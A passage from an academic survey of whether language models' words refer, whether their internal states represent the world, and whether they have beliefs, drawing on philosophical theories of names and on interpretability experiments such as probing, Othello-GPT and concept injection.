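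Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text containing the name is about a famous boxer, then a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This objection succeeds against a version of Cappelen and Dever's account that assigns one source to each spelling. But the account could instead use the source of the information the model is drawing on in a particular context, which in this case is the customer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that everything has causes, and an effect doesn't represent something merely because that thing caused it. So the account still needs to explain what makes the model's use of a name more than an effect of its source.

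Grindrod thinks philosophers should ask whether a language model satisfies a theory of how *language* gets its content. Many ask instead whether it satisfies a theory of how *thoughts* do. A word already belongs to a system that other people have built, so using it meaningfully may take less than having a thought of one's own.

Grindrod's main example is Millikan's theory, in which words, like beavers' tail splashes, get their functions from a history of usefulness. A declarative sentence, for example, has the function of giving hearers true beliefs, whatever is in the speaker's mind. The ants' trail resembles a sentence only by chance, so it isn't part of that history. A model produces a word because of patterns in how people have used it, and those patterns exist partly because the word was useful to people. Grindrod concludes that the word's function helps explain why the model produced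 it, and that this makes the use meaningful.

Grindrod doesn't extend this to a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before it. He says its analysis of the text is too shallow to capture why people use the words they do. But the word "Paris" in that program's output also comes from people who used it for a purpose. His distinction seems more plausible for whole sentences than for single names.

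Grindrod also adapts Evans's later idea that every name belongs to a shared practice with producers and consumers. Producers have dealings with the thing named and add information to the practice. Consumers only draw on that information, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the fullest sense. The Paris resident is a producer for "Paris", and the man who has read one sentence about the city is a consumer. Grindrod thinks language models are consumers too. Evans required consumers to intend to take part in the practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer, but Grindrod drops this requirement. On his view, models use language meaningfully but depend on humans for its connection to the world, which he considers a strength of the view. A model that could recognize the Pont Neuf in new photographs and report that it was closed might have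 some claim to be a producer.

### How a copy can say something new

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the comparison with copying in most detail. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had described language models as a "cultural technology", which passes on what people have written as libraries and printing presses do. On Lederman and Mahowald's version of this view, which they call bibliotechnism, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning their words have must be derivative. If a page about Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier that happened to copy it, the name on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare because it came from a page that someone wrote.

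One objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer by comparing simpler programs, one of which picks single words at random from its training text. Each word it prints is a copy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are in that order by chance, and they judge that the sentence as a whole has no meaning.

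Another program takes a human-written sentence and replaces the names in it with others from the training text. It might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false and perhaps new, but it seems meaningful because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a modern language model preserves a more general feature, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it according to the language's conventions. Models trained on intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit from the training text both the meanings of its words and whatever binds them into a sentence.

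Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that correlate with intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so the difference in meaning would not affect the model.

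This shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean, but externalists already believe that. Oscar and his twin also use the same words to refer to different liquids. An externalist can say that the first model's output is in English and the second's is in English\*, because of where each got its words. The example also changes what the texts mean while leaving them intelligible to their writers, whereas Lederman and Mahowald's test was about what happens when a model trains on meaningless text.

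### A name for the middle arch

Names that a model invents are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a bridge out of keyboard characters and name its parts. The model draws three arches, calls the middle one "Orlo" and writes, "Orlo is wider than the arch on its left." If the middle arch is narrower, the sentence seems false, but it can be false in this way only if "Orlo" refers to the middle arch. That arch didn't exist until the model drew it, so the name can't be a copy of one that already referred to it.

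Lederman and Mahowald use a case of this kind, and another in which they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe him under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. They consider four ways in which human intentions might give such a name its reference:

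- **People who rated the model's answers during training.** Their feedback pushes the model towards answers that people want. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task nearly as well, and they think such a model's invented names would refer too.
- **The model's makers.** A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading refers to that temperature because of what its makers intended. But one team might build a model to chat, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Orlo" referred to the arch in the first model's output and to nothing in the second's.
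- **The user.** She may intend that whatever name the model produces should refer to the part it describes. But a program that strings words together at random could produce the same request by chance, and the model's answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** On Cappelen and Dever's theory, the correct interpretation is the one that would give an interpreter the most knowledge. But suppose that a species of frog evolved to make a noise like the English word "rain" only on nights before rain. English speakers could learn about the weather from the frogs, yet the croak wouldn't be the English word.

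The reply about makers may be stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow. If someone used a thermometer as a paperweight, its readings would arguably still refer to temperatures, because of what instruments of that type are for. But the same argument applies to the two teams' models only if they share some purpose, and Lederman and Mahowald chose their example so that the purposes differ.

A new name might also get its reference from a description, as Kripke allowed for names like "Jack the Ripper". Suppose the model introduces "Orlo" as a name for the middle arch of the bridge it has drawn. Perhaps the old words in that description inherit their reference and pass it on to the new name. But a description normally fixes a name's reference only because someone adopts it for that purpose, and that again seems to involve an intention. The model would also have to pick out this particular bridge.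 Grindrod admits that words like "this" and "that" are a problem for his view, because theories that explain them without intentions usually rely on gestures, tone of voice or what stands out to the eye.

The simplest explanation is that the model intends to name the arch. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretationist can say this without claiming that the model is conscious, provided the intention explains its behavior well. They regard invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy for a more cautious view, on which "Paris" refers in a model's output and "Orlo" doesn't. The drawback of the cautious view is that a sentence which seems plainly false about a badly drawn bridge is not about the bridge.

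### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks both sides treat reference too much as a single link between a word and a thing. We can't look inside other people's minds to check what they are referring to, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris because she answers questions about it, distinguishes it from other places, accepts corrections and returns to it later in the conversation. Rhee calls the structure behind such abilities a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, habits of inference and practices of correction. People build their profiles partly from experience, but on Rhee's account a language model can have only a derivative profile, made from the traces that human dealings with the world have left in text.

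Rhee accepts the argument from history and cites a 2025 version by Steffen Koch, who argues that models' uses of names can inherit their reference through the kind of chain Kripke described. But a chain that leads back to Paris doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee says that explaining this requires looking at how training turns relations between words into weights and activations, from which the model recovers the appropriate part of a profile in each context. As indirect evidence, Rhee cites work that has found activation patterns corresponding to particular people and places.

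This adds usefully to the argument over "bat" and "Muhammad" by suggesting how a model could use one spelling for different things. But a profile may not determine what a name refers to. Luke's tiny profile of Peano fits Gödel better than it fits Peano, yet he still refers to Peano. So perhaps the name's history explains what it refers to, and a profile explains only how well someone uses it.

### What each theory of names implies

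Whether a text-only model's words refer to anything depends on which theory of names is right. On Bertrand Russell's version of the description theory, a speaker associates "Paris" with descriptions, and the words in those descriptions must eventually connect with things she has experienced. Schüle points out that a text-only model has no such experience, so its descriptions lead only to more words and it can't know what "this chair" picks out.

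| Theory of names | "Paris" in a text-only model's output | "Orlo", which the model invented |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's descriptions, resting on experience | Doesn't refer | Doesn't refer |
| Kripke's chain, with an intention required of each user | Refers only if the model intends to follow earlier use | Refers only if the model intends to name the arch |
| A causal chain that copying can extend | Refers, as on a photocopy | Refers only if someone else's intention covers it |
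| Evans's naming practices, as Grindrod adapts them | Refers, with the model as a consumer | Unclear, since no practice exists yet |
| Millikan's functions | Refers, if the word's usefulness helps explain why the model produced it | Refers only if the model's way of coining names has a suitable function |
| Cappelen and Dever's revised externalism | Refers, if the city is the dominant source | Refers, if that interpretation gives readers the most knowledge |

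Most theories that allow the one-sentence reader to refer to Paris can be extended fairly easily to the word "Paris" in a model's output. The exception is a theory that requires an intention of every user, and the photocopy is a good reason to reject that requirement for words, though not for speakers. The word in the model's output therefore more likely than not refers to Paris. Whether the *model* refers to Paris is a further question, and the photocopy doesn't help to answer it, because a photocopier doesn't refer to anything.

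No observation of a model could settle whether reference requires an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree with Mandelkern and Linzen about every word a model produced and every number inside it, and still disagree on this question. Both sides would have to argue from cases, such as the accidental photocopy, and from how well each theory accounts for names as humans use them.

Experiments could provide evidence on whether models have something like the intentions in question. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita intends to refer to the animal because a thought about the animal, not the sports equipment, explains what she says. Researchers could look for an internal state that differs between the two uses of "bat", change it while a model is writing, and see whether the rest of the answer switches from caves to cricket. If it did, the model would have a state that explained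 its choice of words much as Sita's concept explains hers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then ask what made that state about flying mammals.

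## Whether states inside a language model represent things in the world

A language model could have one internal state when "bat" means the animal and another when it means the sports equipment, without either state representing the object. The difference might only reflect that the word appears near "cave" in some texts and near "wicket" in others. Such states would be about words, if they were about anything. So a difference between internal states is not enough to show that the model represents things in the world.

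### A dictionary in Chinese

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty for programs that manipulate symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to other strings, so it never connects a word to a thing in the world. Harnad concluded that the symbols in such a program have meaning only for the people who read them. The symbol grounding problem is how they could have meaning without those people.

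Searle's Chinese Room led Harnad to ask what connects symbols with things, rather than what it takes to understand them, and he thought the problem had a solution. A system could tie a basic stock of symbols to its ability to recognize things through its senses, then learn other symbols from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), much of which is a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad calls these direct and indirect grounding. The man who has read one sentence about Paris has only indirect grounding for the name, but he has seen other cities, whereas a text-only model has no direct grounding for any word.

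A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, rather than working with symbols of the kind Harnad had in mind. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so unlike a word's spelling, a vector's position among the others isn't arbitrary. But closeness to other vectors doesn't connect a vector to anything in the world, just as a dictionary definition only connects a word to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. People use "grounding" for several things, including links with perception, links between words, and the way people in conversation make sure they understand each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, matters to Harnad's problem. They don't claim that a model whose states have this connection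 understands anything.

### What a postage stamp is

One response is to deny that meaning needs such a connection. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) answer Bender and Koller's octopus example by arguing that reference isn't what gives most words their meaning. "Aphid-sized accordion" means something although there are presumably no such accordions. Postage stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or sprout wings and carry the letter themselves. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so knowing it can't be a matter of knowing a list of the things it applies to. People know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

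According to conceptual-role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of *f* = *ma*. Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can think about force because they know how it relates to mass and acceleration. If meaning works this way, we have to look at how a model's states relate to one another to tell whether they have meaning, and knowing that the model was trained on text isn't enough.

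Some of the relations among a model's internal states resemble the relations among human concepts. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study in which a model trained on text arranged color words much as people perceive the colors. In other work, a few examples linking words to what they describe were enough to align a model's arrangement with the real one. Piantadosi and Hill explain the resemblance by noting that people used their concepts to write the text. Physicists can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a complicated system from a single quantity measured over time, and text may similarly be a limited record from which a model can reconstruct how human concepts are related.

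*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies to language models, because their processing doesn't much resemble the inferences the theory describes. The theory also assumes a thinker who can already represent things without language. This is a fair description of people, but Piantadosi and Hill can answer that requiring the same of other kinds of thinker begs the question.

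A harder problem is whether relations among a model's states could ever make one of them about Paris. Suppose a distant planet had an exact copy of Paris, and people there had written the same texts as we have, letter for letter. If engineers there trained a model in the same way, from the same starting weights, it would end up with the same weights as ours. The relations among its states would also be the same, so conceptual role can't make our model's state about Paris and the other model's state about the copy. It could at most supply narrow content, which Oscar and his twin also share. Piantadosi and Hill might accept that, since they regard reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, but reference is hardly optional for "Paris", even if it may be for "justice".

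Copies of Paris aren't a concern in practice, and the relations between places on Earth considerably narrow down what a name could refer to. Paris is about 340 kilometers from London, 1,100 from Rome and 880 from Berlin, and no other big city fits all three figures. A long enough table of accurate distances would fit the world's cities in only one way, even with numbers in place of names. But this works only if we already know that the figures are distances. The permutation that swapped Paris and Rome also changed what "lies on" applied to, and it could do the same to "is 340 kilometers from". Inside a model there are only relations among activations, such as how close two vectors are. Their arrangement doesn't settle whether closeness stands for distance on the ground or for how often two names appear in the same sentence.

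*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a model's states don't represent part of the world just because the two share a structure. Such matches are easy to find, and most of them do nothing in the system. For a match to count as representation, it has to play the right role in how the system works. Experiments would have to show whether text-only models contain matches that do.

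### Information, use and error

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. In outline they are:

1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about the thing.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to do a task.
3. **Error:** the pattern can occur when the thing is otherwise, and the system then goes wrong as a result.

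A rat's place cells seem to meet all three, at least as a functional theorist describes them.

Dretske's strict sense of "information" would rule out error, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, but a weaker sense will do. A pattern *h* carries information about whether a city is in France if

P(the city is in France | *h*) ≠ P(the city is in France).

*Representation in large language models* would drop Harding's error criterion. Harding included it because representing something correctly should explain success and misrepresenting it should explain failure. But someone who correctly represents where the bridge is still won't get across the river if she can't walk, so neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains much alone. That may be a good enough reason to drop the criterion when the question is *whether* a state represents anything, but it is a bad reason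 when the question is *what* the state represents. A state about Paris and a state about the word "Paris" would be wrong in different circumstances, and that may be the only difference between them.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a piece of information off a model's activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to look for the situation that a text describes. Suppose a story says that a chest contains only a key, and that someone then takes the key out. A reader can now label "the chest is empty" as true, "the chest contains a key" as false, and many other statements as unknown. Researchers trained the probe to predict each of these labels from the vectors the model had computed for the story.

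The best-known probes of this kind tested for geographic information. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of models trained on text. They recorded the activations for each name and used them to fit a linear regression that predicted the place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the predictions for places left out of the fitting accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. The continents are recognizable on a plot of the predicted positions.

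It is tempting to say that the model has a map of the world. But the information criterion is very easy to meet. Anyone with an atlas can get the coordinates of Paris from the word "Paris", so the word already carries the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) turns this into a theorem. Let *S* be a sentence, *h*(*S*) the activations that the model computes from it, and *Z* the property that interests us. Computing something from a sentence can't add information to it, so

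I(*Z*; *h*(*S*)) ≤ I(*Z*; *S*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If different sentences always produce different activations, the two sides are equal. Then the activations contain exactly as much information about *Z* as the sentence did, and a sufficiently powerful probe could read *Z* from either.

Gurnee and Tegmark's result is better than that, because their probe was too simple to contain an atlas. It multiplied each activation by a fixed number and added up the results, and it still located towns that had played no part in fitting it. No such sum over the letters of a town's name would do this. So the model had arranged its activations so that places near each other on the ground were easy to group together. (When Gurnee and Tegmark held back every place in a whole country, the probe did worse, so some of its success came from having seen other places nearby.)

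A probe can show that a model's activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. The wear on a typist's keys carries information about the language she writes in, but she doesn't consult it. Place names might end up in geographical order inside a model merely because regional newspapers mention neighboring towns together. To find out whether the model uses that order, researchers have to alter the activations and see how its output changes.

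### Replacing one state with another

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of a board, but it learned to produce legal moves, and probes could read from its activations which squares were black, white or empty. They then altered the activations so that one disc read as white instead of black. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. When another team erased a disc in the same way, the moves again fitted the board without that disc.

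This meets all three criteria. The state carries information about the board, the network depends on it to choose moves, and when the state is wrong, the moves are wrong in the way one would expect. But Othello is about as favorable a case as there could be, because the list of moves completely determines the position and each square has only three possibilities. A description of Paris, by contrast, always leaves some facts about the city open.

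Earlier, in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts about the world by intervening on its internal states. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which would bring it back. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name did much to recover the answer. Meng's team then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also put the tower in Rome when the prompt was worded quite differently, so the edit had done more than replace one word after one phrase.

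An edit of this kind shows that researchers can write a new association into a layer, but it is weaker evidence that the old one was stored there. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layers that mattered most when restored were often not the best ones to edit.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might just have linked "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that recur across many inputs, and labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it. They traced how Dallas features led to Texas features, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin".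 When they replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

This is more convincing than making a model say "Sacramento" by strengthening that word directly, because the researchers changed only which U.S. state the model had arrived at, and the rest of the network completed the step from state to capital. However, the tracing also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two steps. The researchers also said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

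Unlike probing, a large enough intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. This is not much of a problem for the Othello and Dallas results, because the altered networks produced outputs that made sense for a different input rather than incoherent ones.

### Injecting a thought about bread

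Concept injection applies the same technique to what a model reports about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text to get a vector for "all caps". He told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials but not in others, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial with the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

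Lindsey tested whether language models could detect concepts he had inserted into their internal activations. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models he compared, succeeded only about 20 percent of the time, and only when he chose the right layer and strength for the insertion. For a report to count as introspective, he requires that it be accurate and that it depend on the state it describes, without that dependence running through what the model has already written. He also requires that the model register the state before putting it into words, but he has no direct evidence that this happens. He warns that the colorful details in such reports may be made up.

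In another experiment, which bears more closely on representation, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected a bread vector into the activations before that word, it answered that the word was intended. So its answer depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text, and he could make the answer false by tampering with them. The model appears to misrepresent its own earlier state. Because that state is inside the model, this case doesn't raise the question of whether training on text can make a model's states represent the outside world.

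### Texas or "Texas"?

The Dallas experiment leaves two interpretations open. The features it replaced may have been about the state of Texas, or they may have been about the word "Texas" and the words that tend to appear near it. Both interpretations predict that swapping in features for California will produce "Sacramento", because people write "Sacramento" near "capital" and "California" when they describe the actual capital of California. As long as the texts match the facts, changing an internal state and observing the output can't show which interpretation is correct.

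Teleosemantics holds that a state's content depends on what selection or learning favored it for doing. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) applies this view to language models and sets two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and training must have given it the function of carrying that information. Looking back on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the training text reflects the world because people living in the world produced it. People learn about quarks and ancient cities through similar chains.

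The condition about function is the difficult one, and the simplest case suggests an unwelcome answer. Word2vec is a program from 2013 that gives each word a vector from which a small network can predict the words around it. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm of this sort. Millikan asks what has to be the case for the system that uses a representation to succeed. Here the user is the stage that predicts neighboring words, and it succeeds if the word really does occur in those contexts. Mallory concludes that the vector describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears. (It also directs the prediction. Millikan calls signals that do both "pushmi-pullyu" representations, and a beaver's tail splash, which both reports danger and sends the other beavers under water, is one.)

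On this account, the vector for "Paris" is correct if "Paris" often occurs near "Seine" and "Louvre". It would be equally correct if the Louvre were in Lyon and everyone had always written that it was in Paris. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a vector close to the one for "Rome". Mallory thinks that such regularities make the vectors like the bee's dance, where a change in the dance corresponds to a change in the place. But a change in the vectors corresponds to a change in where words occur, not in where things are located.

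*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this largely carries over to large language models. It concludes that when a model has only learned to predict text, its states represent which words occur together, and that further training on people's examples and ratings redirects them towards what people *believe*. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about the further training. They argue that developers reward accurate answers and accuracy depends on how the world is, so the states that survive training do so because they carry information about the world.

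A state that tracks the facts differs from one that tracks people's beliefs when people are wrong. Napoleon was about average height for his time. If every rater thinks he was tiny, a model that gets his height right will get lower ratings, and training will favor whatever state goes with the popular mistake. This supports the view that such states track beliefs. But in most cases the raters are right because of the facts. They believe that Paris is on the Seine because it is. It is then unclear whether the model's state has the function of tracking Paris or of tracking what people think about Paris. The frog raises the same problem, since selection favored a signal that went with flies, with food and with moving specks. Those who think the frog's signal is about food, because food explains why frogs survived, can say that the model's state is about Paris. Those who agree with Neander, and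 look to what the system can respond to, will probably say that it is about text.

Some training doesn't rely on raters. If a computer runs the program a model writes, the reward depends on whether the program works, even if everybody wrongly thought it would. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think, more tentatively, that predicting moves in a board game can be enough to give a model's states the function of representing something other than words or opinions, because Othello-GPT's states persisted through training by tracking the board. The best cases for states with such a function therefore concern programs and games, and the case for geography is weaker.

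*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding, and the conference paper argues that competence about the world doesn't require states directed at the world. That may be right about competence, but the patterns in the text are reliable only because of how things are in places like Paris. A full explanation of the model's success would have to mention those facts, even if no state inside the model represents them.

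### A file written by chance

Teleosemantics was developed for organisms and may not fit networks well. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that the theory explains what content a state has when something in the system already uses that state in an organized way, but not how such a system arises. With beavers, we can point to the animal that splashes and the animals that dive. In a network, training shapes the early and later layers together, and until it has done so, no part of the network counts as using another part's states. The objection identifies a gap in the account of how representation begins, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack representations.

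The theory also faces the Swampman problem. Suppose that a fault in a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to be exactly the weights of a trained model. The file would run and answer questions about Paris as well as the original, but it has no training history. If functions come from history, none of its states represents anything. (An ordinary copy of the weights avoids this problem because its numbers result from the original's training.) *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's theory as a response to Swampman, because it allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. That helps with trained models, but not with the accidental file, which has neither evolved nor learned. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes deciding what an AI system's states represent without relying on functions that depend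 on history. People who find it incredible that Swampman can't see a tree may be influenced by the thought that he is conscious, and fewer will feel strongly that the file's states represent something.

### The Pont Neuf is closed today

A text-only model whose training ended last year can't find out that the Pont Neuf closed this morning, even if it has a state that represents the bridge. The error criterion requires only that a state can be wrong. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether anything would reveal the error.

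Reynolds asks how a mismatch with the facts could affect a system's output, though he doesn't dispute that models' states have content. If a calibrated instrument reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead," standard weights and failed uses can expose a mistake. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but the lead in the sample cannot affect the model's figure.

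The people who wrote the training text had often checked and corrected it, and a model can benefit from that work. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. He says a system has corrective control only if it can detect and repair a *new* discrepancy, through routes that are live and sufficiently independent of what it has already produced. He attributes this control to the whole arrangement of model, records, tools and reviewers, not to the model itself. If he is right, looking up records should help mainly where the model lacked a record, and images should help with some perceptual tasks before they help with calibrated measurement. People's ratings should improve a model's conversational manner before its accuracy. Reynolds accepts that it would count against his account if every addition helped equally with every task.

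His distinction is useful when considering what changes if a model receives images or uses tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for solving Harnad's problem. A network receives a photograph as another array of numbers, and a state that helps it match photographs with captions might represent only patterns of pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help either if the model only translates "go left" into a command for another part of the machine. Searle made a similar point about putting his room inside a robot, although his reason was that the man still wouldn't understand.

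Responses to images make it harder to defend the skeptical view that a language model's states are about words. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. A string of Japanese characters, an English phrase and a red shape in fog have almost nothing in common except their connection to the bridge, so it is strained to say that the feature is about the English words. It might still be about whatever people *call* the Golden Gate Bridge, so the dispute over beliefs and facts remains.

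Training that involves action ties a system's states more closely to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent systems for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on a combination of images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Training preserves some of these systems' states because those states help the robot do what it is supposed to do. If a state represents a cup as being in the wrong place, the robot will fail to grasp it, whatever anyone believes about where the cup is.

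Tools can give a language model information about the world during use, and they can also shape its states during training. If a model tries to book a room near the Pont Neuf and the website shows that the hotel has closed, the system can use that information to try another hotel. But its weights stay the same, so no state has gained a new function from training. If developers instead train the model on many such tasks and reward it only when a booking goes through, states that track real hotels will tend to survive. It is also unclear which part of such a system represents the hotel. The information that the hotel has closed may be stored only in a file of notes that the model reads later, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly expects even a single network to contain several kinds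 of representation.

All these experiments rely on labels that people chose. Linear probes did badly when Li's team labelled each Othello square as black or white, but very well when Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" because it produced moves for both sides and could then use the same rule for each. Researchers could correct the labels because the rules of Othello are known. When a feature responds to Paris and researchers label it "Paris", it may track the city, the region around it, the French government or some grouping for which nobody has a word.

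## Whether a language model believes what it says

Even if a state inside a language model represented the Louvre as being on the left bank of the Seine (it is on the right), the model might not believe that the Louvre is there. A novelist who moves the museum across the river in a story also represents it on the left bank, and so does a tourist who wishes it were there. A belief differs from these other states in the part it plays in reasoning and action. A woman who believes that the Louvre is on the left bank will go to the wrong side of the river to visit it, and will infer that she can walk from there to the Eiffel Tower without crossing the river. The novelist won't do either, because she doesn't believe what she wrote.

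### Theories first or chatbots first

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they check language models against what the leading theories require of each. They think there is strong evidence of representations, but they are less sure about dispositions to act, because it is unclear whether what a chatbot writes is stable enough to count as pursuing a goal. The way models play games suggests that they can form the complex plans that we explain by beliefs and desires, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the data inconclusive. They also mention that models may differ so much from other minds that there is no fact about whether our word "belief" applies to them.

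In a 2024 paper, Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann proposed four standards for when a model's internal state should count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The states should mostly be right about things the model could be expected to know. The model shouldn't treat both a sentence and its negation as true. It should mark claims as true in the same way whether they concern geography or medicine, and it should rely on these states when it produces answers. People meet these standards only roughly, so the standards are best read as matters of degree.

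In a 2025 defense of AI cognition, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, and infer that chatbots have beliefs and desires. They could point out that nobody needs a theory of belief to tell that a neighbor has beliefs, so it seems unfair to demand one for a chatbot. But anyone who agrees with Searle about the Chinese room will challenge the initial observation, saying that a chatbot answers questions only in the sense that a timetable does.

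David Chalmers offers a way to set this dispute aside in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which describes the chatbots people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes this. A good interpretation makes sense of what the system does and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists say that being interpretable in this way is all there is to believing. Chalmers uses the idea only to define "quasi-belief", and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. An engineer can then ask whether a booking agent quasi-believes that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays, and predict which day it will choose, without first settling what belief is.

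In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' remarks into questions. To Congdon, language models seem different in kind from ELIZA, and he thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether the models have actual beliefs. Chalmers can reply that crediting ELIZA with a desire doesn't predict much, since the program can do only a few things. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects instead that quasi-beliefs give hollow explanations that are psychological in name only. That is true of the definition, which doesn't mention anything inside the system, but someone who uses the term can also look inside.

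### A log of a machine's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes working out a system's attitudes from computational facts about it, including facts about its internal workings. This is radical interpretation from a different starting point. Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person, Karl, which nobody could ever collect. Engineers can collect nearly all the facts about a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and can find out what it would do in other conditions.

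Finding out which concepts are active in a model doesn't show how the model combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. We also need to know the model's attitude to the whole proposition. A model that represents that banks often refuse loans to members of some group might believe this, merely suppose it or have it as a goal. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record the first one's attitudes as they changed. A log for a chess program might show that it has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so acquires the goal of moving the queen there.

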